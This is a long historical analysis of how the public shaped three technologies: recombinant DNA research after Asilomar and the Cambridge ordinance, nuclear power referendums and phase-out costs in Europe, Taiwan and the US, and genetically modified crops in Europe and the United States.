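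The participants agreed to resume most work, under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Cobb writes that they accepted rules because they feared the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones. If so, the public had some influence without attending. Cobb also thinks that news of the Stanford patent, which Berg had learned of only weeks earlier, would have made the scientists' offer to regulate themselves look self-serving.

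About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. KION's *The spirit of Asilomar lives on 50 years later* quotes the organisers asking whether that meeting had been responsible self-governance or "closed-door scheming by elites". Cobb, who attended the anniversary, notes that the 1975 participants were almost all white, with few women and nobody from the Global South. The biologist Michael Imperiale told Connecticut Public (2025) that he no longer thinks researchers alone should have a say in how science moves forward. The 2025 organisers invited activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups, but Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetically modified organisms, objects that once again only people the organisers had selected could attend.

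None of this proves that a broader meeting in 1975 would have written different safety rules. The closest thing to a test came in 1976, when a group of lay people studied nearly the same evidence.

By then, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of US medical research, had turned the Asilomar scheme into its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 (least secure) to P4 (most secure) and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. For bacteria rated EK2, no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines covered only research that the NIH supported, so they did not bind private companies.

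### The Cambridge review board

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on gene splicing. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city. It had advertised a public meeting about the plan in a small newspaper notice that did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. But some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, and in June a local weekly ran a cover story about the dispute.

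The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Vellucci gained politically from fights with Harvard, but he also represented an industrial district whose residents had long complained that nobody considered their health when siting factories. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any city. In the recording that accompanies MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room do not understand their abbreviations.

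At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* makes clear that the moratorium applied only to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, although later accounts often describe it as a halt to all gene splicing. The council relied on a state law that let towns prohibit anything that might injure public health. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

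Sullivan explained in a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), why he chose residents as members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were already divided and few had an open mind. The residents he chose included a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None had done research in biology.

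According to Cambridge Day, the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The members then agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council, which had split 5–4 in July, voted 9–0 to adopt nearly all of their recommendations. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci voted with the others after his amendment for a complete ban failed.

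The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, including companies. It banned P4 work and required EK2 bacteria for all P3 experiments. Laboratories had to test whether the organisms they made were resistant to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any were living in their workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member. A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

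The board's view of the danger was close to the scientists' own, which suggests that Asilomar's narrow guest list did not badly distort the conference's judgement of safety. But the residents added protections for workers and neighbours, and gave the city a way to enforce them. They did not take up the philosophical questions that Signer had wanted to discuss. Sullivan had asked them only about public health, and they reported that these questions were outside their remit.

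Some scientists found the new rules burdensome. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city now forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The city's health commissioner was unmoved, and suggested that the lack of sufficiently safe organisms was a good reason to create some.

### The race to clone insulin

Human insulin was the most valuable early prize, because people with diabetes then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Three groups competed to make it in bacteria. Howard Goodman led one at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard. The third was Genentech. Boyer founded it in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, after the patent office gave an encouraging first decision on Stanford's application.

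The safety rules affected each group differently. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. An observer who spent months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Gilbert needed P4 containment to clone the human gene, and Cambridge did not allow P4 work. He took the project to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre, but his team cloned only rat genes there.

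Genentech avoided the strict guidelines on DNA from animal and human cells by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene. The guidelines were strict because DNA from cells might contain unknown viruses, which a gene made from chemicals could not contain. Arthur Riggs, a scientist on the project, later said that the controversy had changed the plan. Genentech's scientists and their partners produced insulin in bacteria in September 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

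Yi concludes that another group might have won without Asilomar. The rules therefore redirected the research to a safer method and may have determined who got rich. But with three groups so close, somebody would probably have made bacterial insulin within a few years whatever the rules. Gilbert's trip also shows the weakness of a local ban, because he could look for a laboratory elsewhere.

Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, two years before its insulin went on sale. The shares were priced at $35 and reached $88 within an hour. That June, the US Supreme Court had ruled 5–4 in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living microbe. The case concerned an oil-eating bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric had made without gene splicing, but the ruling applied equally to spliced organisms.

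A group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin had urged the court to refuse the patent, partly because of the dangers of genetic engineering. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that refusing patents would no more stop research than King Canute could command the tides. He wrote that patents might determine whether hope of reward sped research up or lack of incentive slowed it down, "but that is all". The speed of research mattered a great deal to people who wanted more time to consider the technology.

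### Why the federal rules loosened

In early 1977 a national law looked likely. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* reported that a federal task force had recommended legislation and that members of Congress were drafting bills. Protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences that March by singing "We shall not be cloned". Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over the next few years, but none became law. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978, and by about 1982 little remained of them.

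New evidence was one reason. In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that foreign DNA would not make the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause epidemics. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium was unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident. Then NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

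The other reason was lobbying. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978) describes how the Cambridge hearings shocked scientists into defending their position. Cohen campaigned against legislation while Stanford's patent application was pending. He supplied some of the evidence himself, with experiments suggesting that bacteria could recombine DNA from different species on their own. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored one of the strictest bills, withdrew his support for it in September 1977, citing similar new evidence. Congress lost interest before the mouse experiment, the first direct test of the main fear, had produced results.

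In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, the historian Susan Wright (2016) gives most weight to interests, arguing that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the issue by exerting influence while the technical problems remained unresolved. Evidence from Britain partly supports this view. The British advisory committee included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and for about two years British policy differed from American policy. The policies converged after 1978, as ministers worried about foreign competition. But the same reassuring evidence was available in both countries, so the policies might have converged without pressure from industry.

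Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, was complaining by early 1979 that the NIH was relaxing its rules too slowly. Commercial interest does not easily explain her change of mind. No one has since traced a public health crisis to this research. Lobbying probably explains why Congress passed no law and why the rules loosened so quickly, but the evidence better explains why so few scientists wanted to restore them. The public did gain something at the national level in late 1978, when the NIH added more people from outside science to its advisory committee.

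### Rules that companies came to want

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on that committee, estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set research back by two or three years at most. The estimate appears in his foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. Scientists imposed much of that delay on themselves. The Cambridge moratorium added about six months for a few laboratories. Harvard's P3 laboratory did not open until late 1978, but building it would have taken some of that time anyway.

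The local conditions lasted much longer than the delay, and Scheffler disagrees with Wright about their effect. Wright criticised how scientists had escaped outside control, but Scheffler thinks she still assumed that light regulation was good for them. Scheffler argues that companies came to prefer strict but settled rules. In 1980 Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, chose Cambridge for its US laboratory. One of its executives reasoned that the battle there was over, whereas neighbouring towns might do anything.

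The Genetics Institute, a rival founded by another Harvard scientist, picked a building in Somerville, which borders Cambridge but had no rules on gene splicing. About 200 residents came to a meeting about the plan, and the city would not grant a permit. Such a permit is a chokepoint, a step that developers cannot avoid and that others can block. The company gave up the site, met more opposition in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

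The council had accidentally repealed Cambridge's own rules in 1978, and Biogen helped negotiate their replacement. When the review board met again, it found that many buildings near the site relied on wooden sewers that were more than a century old and leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. It rejected annual permit renewals but accepted annual inspections, and the council passed the revised ordinance 8–1 in April 1981. Banks and landlords later asked the city for proof that a company had gone through the approval process. By 2024, about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

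Scheffler presents convincing evidence that strict local rules did not drive the industry away, but weaker evidence that they attracted it. Biogen's American advisers wanted above all to be near Harvard and MIT, and California's companies grew quickly under looser rules. Genentech had settled in South San Francisco partly to avoid towns where people were demanding regulation.

Residents' objections also faded as the industry began to offer economic benefits. Cambridge had lost many of its factories, and a 1980 state limit on property taxes made new businesses more valuable to the city. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, nobody came to the hearings to object. Before a vote that year on the Genetics Institute's site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company and its taxes in Cambridge.

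## Nuclear power: votes that stopped reactors

The public has many chances to stop a nuclear power station, because it takes years to build, needs a licence and stands in full view of its neighbours. It also cannot be moved, whereas Gilbert could look abroad for a laboratory when Cambridge would not allow his experiments. In the 1970s many rich countries planned to build reactors of broadly similar designs, but only some let their citizens vote on them, which allows a rough comparison.

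### The referendums

Austria had already finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when protests, including a hunger strike outside parliament, pushed Chancellor Bruno Kreisky into calling a referendum. According to Wikipedia's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, voters were asked whether a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, including the start-up of Zwentendorf, should come into force. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted no. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) puts the margin at 29,469 votes.

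Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him more than against the reactor. The margin was so small that they may have decided the result. He stayed in office, and in December parliament banned nuclear power. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, the owners kept 200 employees there until 1985 in case politicians changed their minds. *After the referendum*, a history of the plant, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or €1.02 billion. Meanwhile, utilities built a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr to supply the missing electricity.

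Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. All three options on the ballot, called "lines", would have ended nuclear power eventually. The official report, Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), prints their wording. Lines 1 and 2 would have phased reactors out as fast as jobs and prosperity allowed, but would first have used up to twelve of them. Only six were running at the time. Line 2 added that national and local authorities should own the plants. Line 3 would have closed the six within ten years and opened no more. Line 2 won 39.1% of the vote, Line 3 38.7% and Line 1 18.9%.

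Parliament took this as a vote for a phase-out and set a deadline of 2010. But the CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memo written twelve days after the vote, combined Lines 1 and 2 and reported that Swedes had accepted an expansion of nuclear power by 58% to 39%. Sweden went on to run all twelve reactors, which was closer to the CIA's reading than to Parliament's.

Vattenfall's *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned power company, reports that in 1988, after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, parliament scheduled two reactor closures for 1995 and 1996. The energy minister called the decision irrevocable, but parliament dropped those dates in 1991 and the 2010 deadline in 1997. Two reactors at Barsebäck did close, in 1999 and 2005, and four more reactors closed between 2016 and 2020. *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes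 those four closures to poor profits, but a special tax on reactors and the cost of new safety equipment had contributed to the poor profits. Politicians had chosen the tax, so the closures were partly political.

Italians first voted on nuclear power in November 1987. Three questions proposed repealing the government's power to impose a site when local authorities would not agree to one, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the national utility's right to join nuclear projects abroad. Majorities of 72% to 81% voted for repeal. None of the questions was about closing reactors, but governments treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole, and the last two plants closed in 1990 (World Nuclear News, *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*, 2026).

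A later government tried to restart the programme, but in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected new reactors. Turnout was about 55%, and the 94% figure exaggerates how much Italians agreed. Such a referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate votes, so supporters of nuclear power had good reason to stay at home.

### Germany and France

Germany also abandoned nuclear power, but without a national referendum. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the movement that followed helped to create the Green party, which entered the federal government in 1998. That government agreed a phase-out with the utilities in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then changed course within a week of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, with an important state election less than two weeks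 away. It closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors that year and set a date of 2022 for the rest.

Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a poll that month for the broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans thought the nuclear exit was wrong and 34% thought it was right. By then the utilities had spent years winding down staffing, fuel orders and safety reviews in preparation for closure. Technological momentum, which usually helps keep an existing technology in use, had made the exit hard to reverse.

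France, by contrast, launched a huge nuclear programme without a referendum or a vote in parliament. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced it in March 1974, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, and France had little oil or gas of its own. By the early 2000s, a single state utility, EDF, was running 58 reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

In France, tens of thousands of people marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, and a police grenade killed one of them. After years of local resistance, President François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981, but he kept most of the nuclear programme. In a 1986 article comparing the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that their different results owed much to political institutions.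 French protesters had few ways to influence decisions, while German and American opponents could use courts and licensing hearings to delay construction for years.

### How opposition raises the cost of a reactor

Opponents can stop reactors without a national vote by making them too expensive, for example by delaying their licences. In 1971 opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a lawsuit that obliged the federal regulator to study environmental effects more thoroughly, and the regulator stopped issuing licences for about 18 months. Delay adds the most cost late in construction, when the builder is paying interest on nearly the whole price. A company that has borrowed $4 billion at 10% owes $5.3 billion after a three-year delay, even if it builds nothing more.

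Redesigning a plant during construction is often worse. After an accident, a regulator may order changes to half-built plants, and workers then have to remove finished pipes and cables before installing new ones. The extra work also delays completion, which adds interest on the construction loans.

Higher costs also mean fewer plants, so the industry learns less from building them. Suppose the first reactor costs $5 billion and, as in the earlier example, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20%. The eighth reactor, after three doublings, costs $2.56 billion and the sixteenth $2.05 billion. If stricter rules add 50% to the cost of every reactor, and the industry stops at eight as a result, the last one costs $3.84 billion. That is almost $1.8 billion more than the sixteenth would have cost without the rules. The rules alone would have added only about $1 billion to the cost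 of the sixteenth, and the rest of the difference comes from stopping early.

### How much of the cost was due to regulation

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of Korzekwa's essay, safety oversight made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. The essay also cites a 2017 paper in which Peter Lang calculated that nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much if the early rate of learning had continued. This projection assumes that a trend from the industry's first years would have lasted almost half a century, which happens with few technologies. Some of the early low prices also had little to do with learning. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices to win customers, and lost heavily on them.

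Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT looked for the causes more directly in a 2020 paper in *Joule* that broke down the cost of American plants. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. They also found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, whereas a learning curve predicts that they would cost less. Some of the extra engineers and supervisors were presumably there to satisfy inspectors, so regulation may account for part of the soft costs too.

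Management clearly affected costs. Among utilities that finished plants in the mid-1980s under the same federal regulator, some paid more than twice as much per kilowatt as others. In 1985 Forbes magazine called the American nuclear programme "the largest managerial disaster in business history". Interest rates were also exceptionally high, peaking in 1980, when banks charged even their best customers more than 20%.

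Utilities also cancelled reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, which nearly doubles it in a decade. After 1973 growth fell to around 2.5% a year, which adds only 28% in a decade. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973 that was still unfinished at the end of the century. They had begun cancelling reactors well before the accident at Three Mile Island, and they cancelled coal plants as well.

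Reactor costs also rose in France, which had a strong state, one builder and standard designs. Arnulf Grubler estimated in 2010 that the cost per kilowatt had more than doubled over the programme. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque later used official accounts and found a smaller rise. In their analysis, costs fell when EDF repeated a design and rose when it moved to a larger one. So reactors can become more expensive even where opponents have little power. On this evidence, regulation and opposition probably explain a substantial part of the American increase, but nothing close to a tenfold rise.

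### What the phase-outs cost

The best-studied phase-out is Germany's. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that it costs society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model, and found that mostly coal plants, along with electricity from abroad, made up for the closed reactors. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels. They concluded that the benefits of the phase-out could exceed its cost only if one greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

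The most often repeated figure is an older, larger one from a 2019 draft, in which Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the draft's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Those deaths accounted for more than 70% of the $12 billion, which works out at nearly $8 million each. Placing a lower value on each life would reduce the cost estimate without changing the number of deaths.

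Supporters of the phase-out dispute the comparison. They argue that closing reactors made room for wind and solar power and strengthened the political case for them, so Germany might have built less of both if it had kept its reactors. If they are right, the study overstates the cost, though it is hard to see how renewables could have replaced the reactors in the first few years. Coal burning also fell in Germany in 2023, the year the last reactors closed, but it would probably have fallen further if they had kept running.

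Some other estimates are much rougher. Anthropocene Institute's *Save Maanshan*, a page from a group that supports nuclear power, attributes 742 premature deaths to the closure of Taiwan's last plant, assuming that coal replaced all 30.28 terawatt-hours of lost electricity. That is about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, the figure for coal in a widely used 2007 study by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. Their figure for gas was 2.8. Taiwan planned to get half its electricity from gas and 30% from coal. If gas had replaced all of the lost electricity, the same method would give about 85 deaths. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* suggests that countries that resisted nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, but shows no calculation.

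### The reversals

By the end of 2026, Sweden, Italy and Taiwan had moved back towards nuclear power, but none had a new reactor under construction.

Sweden has gone furthest of the three. Since 2022 its parliament has removed a limit of ten reactors and approved state loans for new ones. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) describes the leading project, three small reactors near the Ringhals plant, with the first due in the mid-2030s. The state will own 60% and may put in up to 34.3 billion kronor during construction. *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that four parties agreed in November 2026 to form a government that would continue the expansion. One of them, the Centre party, won office in 1976 on a promise to close every reactor by 1985.

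Swedish opinion changed first. *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen* (Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand, 2026) traces the change through annual surveys. In 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, 12% wanted to use nuclear power in the long run and 75% wanted to phase it out. By 2025 the figures were 49% and 30%. The change was not steady. Support was only 26% in 2017, then rose from 31% in 2020 to 54% in 2022, when the parties of the right campaigned for new reactors. Electricity prices were also rising, so it is hard to say how far voters led the politicians or followed them.

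Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In an October 2025 poll for the Analysis Group (2026), an energy industry and university network, 56% wanted to keep nuclear power and build more if necessary, and only 5% wanted politicians to close it. But people can support reactors in general and still refuse one nearby. In June 2026, about 61% of voters in the town of Karlshamn opposed a proposed plant in an advisory vote, and the developer gave up the site.

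Italy's Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law in September 2026. The law does not authorise any power stations (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026), but gives the government twelve months to write the rules for them. The government's reasons include climate targets, the loss of energy security after Russia invaded Ukraine, and rising demand from sources such as data centres (Zampano, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). A June 2026 poll found 55% in favour of new types of reactor. Five years earlier, only a third had wanted even to reconsider nuclear power, though the two polls asked different questions.

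Taiwan shows how little a vote can achieve when the government disagrees with it. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, when the issue was also a way to challenge an authoritarian government (Global Taiwan Institute, *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot*, 2026). In 2018 voters repealed the law requiring a phase-out by 2025. Two months later the economy minister said that no plant would restart or run longer than planned, citing strong public objection among other reasons. The last reactor closed on schedule in May 2025. That August, voters in another referendum favored restarting it by almost three to one, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

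The third attempt succeeded on 28 November 2026, when about 62% voted to use nuclear power and abandon the phase-out. The 7.4 million votes in favour passed the threshold of 5 million, but World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes that even this result does not authorise a restart. The parties behind the referendum had argued that chip makers and the AI industry needed steady, affordable power. Fuel prices helped their case, adding more than NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) to the state utility's gas costs by the end of August, according to Liu (2026) in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*. The government had also begun to shift before the vote. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) shows that officials were already examining the utility's restart plan in September.

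The effect of AI is clearest in the United States. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for a closed plant in Iowa, and President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator that year to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The new factor was rich customers who wanted a lot of electricity quickly. Public support for nuclear power had been about as high in 2010, when companies started very few reactors. In Gallup's polls it was 62% that year, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025.

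In Sweden and Italy, the return to nuclear power is due more to changed public opinion, energy security and climate policy than to AI. In all four countries, politicians became more willing to build or reopen reactors as the alternatives became more expensive or less reliable.

### Whether the votes changed the technology's course

Austria and Italy stopped nuclear power within their borders. Austria gave up a plant it had already paid for and has done without reactors for 48 years. Sweden's vote first allowed an expansion and later led to a partial, much-delayed phase-out.

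But much of the demand shifted to coal and to foreign reactors. Austria burned coal at Dürnrohr, Germany burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and Italy became one of Europe's largest users of nuclear electricity from its neighbours. This fits the argument that people can give up a technology when they have a substitute, although these substitutes were worse in some ways. If the German estimates are even roughly right, Germany accepted an alternative that added billions of euros a year in costs and caused hundreds of deaths, to avoid a danger that its citizens feared more.

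The effect on the technology worldwide is harder to judge. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, probably partly because the industry lost experience in building reactors. A utility in Georgia finished two reactors in 2023 and 2024, the first in decades that an American company had both started and completed. They were seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, although the state's politicians had supported them throughout. Sweden's heavy subsidies suggest a similar problem. The power company Fortum concluded in 2025 that new Nordic reactors would be unprofitable unless the state shared the risk.

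Public opposition was not the only cause of that, because weak demand and high interest rates had already stopped American orders before most of these votes. In China, where citizens could not vote on the programme, builders kept working and cut costs by about half during the 2000s, according to a 2025 study in *Nature* by Shangwei Liu and colleagues. Western voters may have delayed cheaper reactors in their own countries by decades, but they did not stop China from learning to build them.

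## Genetically modified crops: Europe and the United States

In 1996 American farmers planted the first large commercial crops of genetically modified (GM) soya and maize, which contain genes spliced in from bacteria. Monsanto, a US chemical and seed company, sold a soya bean that survives its weedkiller Roundup, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt maize makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. GM varieties now cover more than 90% of US maize and soya land. In the European Union (EU), farmers may grow only one GM crop, a Bt maize called MON810. It covers less than 1% of the EU's maize land, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal.

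The same companies offered much the same seeds in Europe and the United States, and Americans did not especially want to eat GM food either. The two places differed mainly in who could refuse it.

### Who had to agree in America

Monsanto's customers were farmers, and its genetically modified (GM) seeds saved them work and insecticide. Roundup-tolerant soya grew from 17% of US soya land in 1997 to 68% in 2001. Most of the GM harvest became animal feed, oil, syrup or fuel, so few people saw a product they recognised as GM. The US Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that food from GM plants needed no special label if it was otherwise like ordinary food.

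In polls, about nine in ten Americans said they wanted labels on GM food. Californians rejected mandatory labels by 51% to 49% in 2012, after Monsanto and other opponents had spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as the supporters. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, but within weeks Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule, which lets companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone. By then GM ingredients were in most processed food, and removing them would have been expensive.

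### How supermarkets closed the European market

European shoppers bought GM food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarkets, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The purée was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assurances that beef was safe. *The origins of the debate*, a chapter by the official evaluators of a later British consultation, lists the BSE disaster among the failures behind public distrust. The first American GM soya reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* contrasts the reaction to the soya with the quiet arrival of GM tomato purée.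 Shoppers could avoid the purée, but soya was in a large share of processed foods and nobody could tell which of them contained GM beans. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. Other scientists found serious faults in his experiment, but it dominated the British press for weeks early in 1999.

Iceland, a frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Larger chains followed in early 1999. In the last week of April, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé all said they would do the same. Shops also stopped selling the tomato purée.

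A supermarket has good reason to give in to a small minority of shoppers who object to GM ingredients. Suppose it makes a profit of £5 on every £100 of sales, and using GM ingredients in a tenth of its goods would make those goods 1% cheaper to supply, saving 10p. A shopper who objects to one product can take a whole week's shopping elsewhere, so losing 2% of customers, too few to notice in a poll, would cancel the saving. Once every chain had removed GM ingredients, none wanted to be the first to bring them back. Competition therefore helped to keep the restraint in place, whereas it had made restraint difficult in the race between two developers.

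The polls support the idea that shops were not simply following majority opinion. In surveys by the polling company MORI, collected in Ipsos' *GM Food*, 50% of Britons opposed GM food in December 1996 and 58% in June 1998. That rise was modest compared with the change in what shops sold, and the survey method had also changed. Opposition then fell from 56% in February 2003 to 36% that summer, mostly because more people had no view either way, but the supermarkets did not change their policy.

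A few large buyers could close the market for a GM crop in America too. Monsanto sold a beetle-resistant GM potato there, and farmers liked it. Around 2000, McDonald's and the chip maker McCain told their suppliers they did not want it, and Monsanto stopped selling it in 2001. Americans ate GM soya every day, but a famous restaurant chain could easily refuse GM potatoes.

Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in May 2004, before it reached the market. North American farmers export about half of their wheat, and millers in Japan and Europe had said they would not buy it if it was GM. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then sold western Canada's crop, reported that buyers of about four-fifths of it wanted a guarantee that it was not GM. Because grain from different farms mixes in storage, even farmers who did not plant the new wheat could have lost customers. Monsanto partly blamed a real decline in the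 area planted with spring wheat, but many farmers had also openly opposed the GM wheat because of the risk to exports. In 2020, Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat, but it held back sales until Brazil, its biggest customer, agreed to import it.

### A moratorium, labels and national opt-outs

The EU approved no new GM crop for more than five years after October 1998. Approvals stopped because enough governments declined to vote for them, without any law imposing a moratorium. In June 1999 five of these governments, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM material through the food chain. In Britain, the government and the industry agreed on a voluntary halt to commercial planting, the environmental news service edie reported at the time.

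The new rules took effect in April 2004 and, according to BioWorld, required labels on food and feed with more than 0.9% GM content. They covered even oil in which no laboratory could detect modified DNA, but not meat, milk or eggs from animals given GM feed. The labels were meant to let shoppers choose, but shoppers had little choice because most supermarkets avoided stocking products that needed a label.

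UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) notes that the moratorium led the United States and others to file a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that six countries' national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. By then the EU had already resumed approvals, mainly for imports. The WTO had no power over what supermarkets chose to sell.

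Governments kept disagreeing about cultivation, and in 2015 the EU let each country refuse a GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries opted out completely within months, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The seed companies did not contest the opt-outs.

### The "GM Nation?" debate

In the summer of 2003 the British government held a public debate, "GM Nation?", before deciding whether farmers could plant GM crops commercially. Workshops made up mostly of people with no involvement in the issue first chose the questions. Six regional events followed in June, then between 400 and 700 local meetings over about six weeks. Anyone could attend or fill in a form.

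The organisers knew this would attract people with strong opinions, so they also set up ten control groups of people who were not already involved. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. The exercise cost £500,000, after the organisers persuaded ministers to double the budget. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until that June, told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

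The organisers received 36,557 forms. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reproduces part of the official report in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). More than half of the respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops in Britain, and only 2% would accept them whatever the circumstances. CropGen, an industry-funded lobby group, objected that anti-GM organisations had run many of the meetings.

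To check the result, the debate's independent evaluators had MORI interview a representative sample of 1,363 people that summer. The questions were similar but not identical.

| | "GM Nation?" forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| Overall view | 54% never want GM crops grown in the UK | 36% oppose GM food, 13% support it |

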